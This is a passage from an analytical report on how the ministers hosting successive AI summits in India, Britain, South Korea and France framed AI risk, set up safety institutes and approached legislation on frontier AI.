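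For some time, Vaishnaw stressed the technical side of managing AI risk. At a 2025 conference run by the broadcaster NDTV, he said the world of AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV, *'India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon'*). In Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, he contrasted India with Europe, where he saw a tilt towards laws and regulatory bodies. He said many countries treated AI safety mainly as a legal problem, whereas India had taken "a technical approach".

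India's AI Safety Institute follows the same thinking. Vaishnaw announced it on 30 January 2025, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government on science, described its approach as techno-legal. It is more a network than a laboratory. Research and academic institutions and private companies join a central hub and take on projects, according to *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published by the government's IndiaAI programme. New India Samachar (2026) also listed start-ups and government bodies as participants. Such a network can draw on expertise from across the country, but it is probably less suited to examining an unreleased frontier model, since a developer would be reluctant to share its secrets with so many partners.

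Vaishnaw spoke of risk more readily as host of the New Delhi summit than he had after Paris. In February 2025, he listed the Paris statement's themes, starting with access to AI infrastructure and ending with safe and trusted governance, as Daily Excelsior reported. On 16 February 2026, he asked how countries could "maximise the benefits while containing the harms", according to Outlook Business (2026). He warned that misinformation and deepfakes were attacking the foundations of society, and questioned whether AI companies were rewarding creators fairly for the work used in training. He also said that day that India was discussing solutions for deepfakes with more than 30 countries, according to Republic World's *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026).

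In his welcome address on 19 February, Vaishnaw asked the "topmost brains" at the summit to suggest ways to reduce the risks, and acknowledged the disruption facing India's IT industry (Business Today, 2026). The next day he told journalists that regulating AI and deepfakes was urgent and that India's "template" had won international acclaim (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He was franker about risk than the summit's declaration, but the harms he described were to public trust, creative work and jobs, and he did not present loss of control as a central problem.

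Vaishnaw has since changed his mind about legislation. In December 2025 the government told India's upper house that existing laws and industry regulators could deal with AI, and that India did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw told a news agency that India needed a new law specifically for AI, because the world had changed since its Information Technology Act of 2000. A columnist for IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, wrote that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position.

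On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 23 October he returned to the NDTV conference and said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that now required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he also urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, but he did not explain why he had changed his position.

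Vaishnaw's "threshold" was a political judgement about AI in general and has little to do with the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. He no longer thinks India's existing laws are enough, but he still supports the techno-legal approach. On 8 October he repeated that law alone could not regulate AI, and said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks.

Promotion has arguably still come first. India already offers researchers and companies subsidised AI chips at a third of the global cost, and in October Vaishnaw announced a tender for 5,000 more, when the law had not yet reached consultation. His best answer to this criticism is the set of rules the government tightened in February 2026, which now require online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. This duty is binding and addresses the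 harm he considers most pressing, but it applies to the platforms that spread deepfakes and leaves open what India will require of the companies that build advanced models.

The consultation paper was supposed to help settle such questions, but it had not appeared by 6 December. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Vaishnaw had described the paper mostly in terms of deepfakes, cybersecurity and harm to users, and his officials may have decided that focus was too narrow.

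## What did the ministers of the earlier host countries say and do about AI risk?

Michelle Donelan, Lee Jong-ho, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle had all left their posts before the New Delhi summit, so it is harder to trace how their views changed than it is with Teo, Al Olama or Vaishnaw. Between them, they launched, planned or reshaped the state-backed institutes that test AI in Britain, South Korea and France. None of the four brought in a national law on frontier AI.

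### Michelle Donelan

Donelan opened the Bletchley summit by admitting that people disagreed about whether, how and when the risks of frontier AI would materialise. According to the text of her speech, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she said those present had a responsibility to prevent the risks anyway, and could not leave this to "chance, neglect, or to private actors alone". She quoted I.J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley with Alan Turing: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

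She cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments agreed within two years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The comparison makes AI diplomacy look better than it is, because the treaty required governments to cut production of particular chemicals, while the Bletchley Declaration, which Donelan called a landmark, imposed no obligations.

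That afternoon she chaired a roundtable on how developers should scale up their models' capabilities responsibly. A responsible scaling policy sets risk thresholds for a company's models and states what the company will do if a model reaches one. According to the UK government's summary, the participants disagreed about how far companies should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. They thought company policies had improved but needed more work, which had to be finished in "months, not years".

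The participants also thought that these policies are only a baseline and "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". They wanted standard benchmarks from trusted outsiders, such as the new British and American safety institutes. This makes sense because a company can usually pass a test it designed itself. As with Teo's roundtable, the summary may not reflect the chair's own views.

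François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. Its participants thought that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Their call for "global and decisive action now" therefore rested mostly on their expectation that the danger would grow as models became more capable and more widely available. They wanted governments to add to the companies' safeguards, especially through testing.

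By the Seoul summit, Donelan was dividing the work into two phases (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*). In the first, from Bletchley to Seoul, governments had put AI on their agendas and worked out how institutes could evaluate models. In the second, they would also pursue "systemic safety", her term for preparing society for AI as well as making the models safe. For example, a bank that confirms large transfers through a second channel is protected against fraudsters who clone a customer's voice, even if the cloning software has no safeguards.

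Britain's institute had just published tests that gave good reason to want this second layer of protection. All five of the publicly available models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Donelan announced £8.5 million in grants for research on systemic safety, and her department said the institute would open an office in San Francisco, near several of the largest AI companies.

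Donelan was in less of a hurry to legislate. She told the PA news agency that legislation had to come "at the right time", because a law could be out of date before it was published and the government needed to understand the risks first. Her point was fair for a young science, but she did not say how anybody would know that the right time had come, and her own roundtable had concluded that company policies were no substitute for regulation. She never had to resolve this, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on the day the Seoul summit ended, and the Conservatives lost it. When she left office, the institute could test models but had no legal power to demand access to them or to stop a release.

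### Lee Jong-ho

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Lee published *Trustworthy, safe AI will provide opportunity for global common prosperity* (2023) in The Korea Times. The article opens with *The Terminator* and Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, but Lee went on to discuss more ordinary harms, such as convincing false answers and faked images of celebrities. He argued mainly that AI products without assurances of safety would not sell, so safety policy would help Korean companies to export. The measures he listed included voluntary guidelines for companies, research into false answers and bias, and a review of watermarks for AI-generated material.

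At Bletchley, Lee also said that governments had to make AI adequately safe "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). His delegation told other governments that Korea favoured minimal regulation, according to *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT.

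According to the same ministry account, other countries at Bletchley asked Korea, as the next host, to look for additional subjects, which helps explain why the agenda in Seoul was broader. Lee suggested low-power AI chips, which would reduce the technology's electricity use and carbon emissions. The day before the Seoul summit, an official in his ministry, Song Sang-hoon, said that Korea would present safety, innovation and inclusion as the three goals of AI governance, "expanding beyond AI safety alone" (The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*). The president announced the same change in Yoon's *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so the decision was not Lee's alone.

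Lee told the ministers in his welcoming remarks that generative AI had developed faster than expected in the six months since Bletchley, and that concern about its risks and side effects had grown (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*). The ministers discussed side effects including those on energy, the environment and jobs. Afterwards, Lee hoped for a "Seoul Effect" that would bring countries together behind all three goals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. Donelan had already talked about a "Bletchley effect".

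Low-power chips were a convenient subject for South Korea, which makes a large share of the world's memory chips, though AI's demand for electricity is also a real problem. CSIS saw "some merit" in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unique. It also pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own safety institutes, so governments would soon be able to do much more testing. The summit also kept the plan for risk thresholds despite its broader agenda.

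After Bletchley, Lee had promised only to review the idea of a Korean institute (The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*). In Seoul he committed to opening one at ETRI, a state-funded electronics laboratory, and told reporters, "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society" (Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). It opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024, within the year, as he had promised, but three months after he left office.

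The institute's remit covers the technical limits of AI, misuse and loss of control (The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*). Its first head, the information security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would help Korean companies reduce risks that might hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024)). Kim had also talked to European officials about how Korean firms might obtain exemptions from rules in Europe. The institute's website lists helping Korean AI companies expand abroad as part of its mission (Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*).

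This is awkward for the institute, because its consortium of 24 organisations includes Naver, one of the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul, and Naver develops models that the institute might need to test. But a company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to an institute that helps it than to a regulator.

Korean law has since gone further than the voluntary guidelines Lee preferred. At the opening, Kim still hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*. The Assembly passed it a month later, and it took effect in January 2026. Korea now has transparency, safety and accountability obligations for high-risk and generative AI, according to the OECD.

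### Clara Chappaz

In the months before the Paris summit, the French organisers talked mostly about opportunity. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the French technology news site Maddyness that it would be a mix of a diplomatic event, the VivaTech trade fair and Choose France, an annual gathering for foreign investors. Chappaz promised many announcements.

On 31 January 2025, Chappaz inaugurated France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). It brings together four existing bodies: the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). Chappaz said the institute would "build trust, and enable all the people to use AI in confidence", Indiplomacy reported. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a French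 government brochure, called the institute a first in Europe, but Britain had launched its own more than a year earlier.

Chappaz explained her views to the French parliament's foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025, five weeks after the summit. According to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she said that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses can be good or bad. She therefore welcomed the EU's AI Act as a law on the uses of AI and not on the technology, and promised that France would apply it in a way that favoured innovation. The act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, however their customers use them, which her description leaves out.

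The risks she discussed came mainly from hostile people and from dependence on American and Chinese technology. She cited the faked video of March 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. She conceded that, according to ANSSI, people do not necessarily need AI to interfere in another country's politics. She did not discuss loss of control over AI.

A deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, asked what resources INESIA would have and whether it might become a small observatory with no influence. Chappaz replied that the government had chosen to pool the strengths of existing institutes because a new body would have cost more. She gave no budget. Pooling has an obvious advantage, since LNE alone had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. But without a budget or staff number, it is hard to tell how much testing INESIA added to what its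 members already did.

Critics thought the summit itself had downgraded safety. In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet complained that France had sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's dangers, and played down "exaggerated anxieties". Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Donelan, by contrast, had opened the first summit fifteen months earlier by recommending that people take science fiction seriously.

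Chappaz told the committee that the summit had put security "at the heart of the issues", even though it was not called a safety summit. The French word she used, *sécurité*, covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers. She was answering a question about terrorists and organised crime, and said that cooperation would help France fight criminals on equal terms. This may be a good answer about crime, but it does not address the critics' complaint, which was largely about whether developers can control their own systems. INESIA's membership of the international network of safety institutes is better evidence for her side.

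She was firmer about European rules. After Vice President Vance attacked regulation in Paris, she said that a company wanting to grow in Europe had to follow those rules. She still hoped to persuade Britain to support the Paris statement, and said that Britain had been closely involved in the preparations.

Her later work as minister was mainly about adoption and security. At a parliamentary defence committee hearing, she spoke of "immense challenges" in responding to cyber and AI threats (Assemblée nationale). In July 2025 she led the launch of "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), the government's plan to spread AI to every company in France (French government, *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises*, 2025).

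### Peter Kyle

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some reporters saw this as a retreat. Meyer (2025) ran under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

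Kyle argued that the new name was closer to what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists studying the most serious risks, and that they did not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

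In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the announcement also called the change a "reset", and the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

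Kyle used stronger language about loss of control than Donelan or Lee had in their summit speeches. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs". He cited the International AI Safety Report, which Campos and Touzet say the French had sidelined, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also said the institute's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

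Kyle's speech and letter show that the government had not dropped the subject of loss of control. A journalist could reasonably have concluded otherwise from the official announcement, which does not mention it and gives weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse as examples. The critics have a better case on social harms, because the institute's remit in 2023 included bias and misinformation, and Kyle moved bias elsewhere.

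The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems have weaknesses that could endanger national security. Kyle had described the laboratory's job as assessing "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, but this did not rule out using the models for military or security purposes.

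On the day it renamed the institute, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. Britain was seeking help from a company whose models its institute evaluates, a conflict of interest much like the Korean one.

In Munich, Kyle presented worrying findings from the institute. In 2024, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers had got around the safeguards of every model they examined. These findings could have supported a case for binding rules, but Kyle reassured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and did not mention the law on frontier AI that his party had promised.

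Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Kyle introduced no such bill in his 14 months in the post, and the government had still not introduced one by December 2026. In practice, Labour has waited, as Donelan had wanted to do until the time was right. Companies still cooperate with the institute voluntarily, and developers have no specific legal duty to keep a model off the British market if it does badly in the institute's tests.
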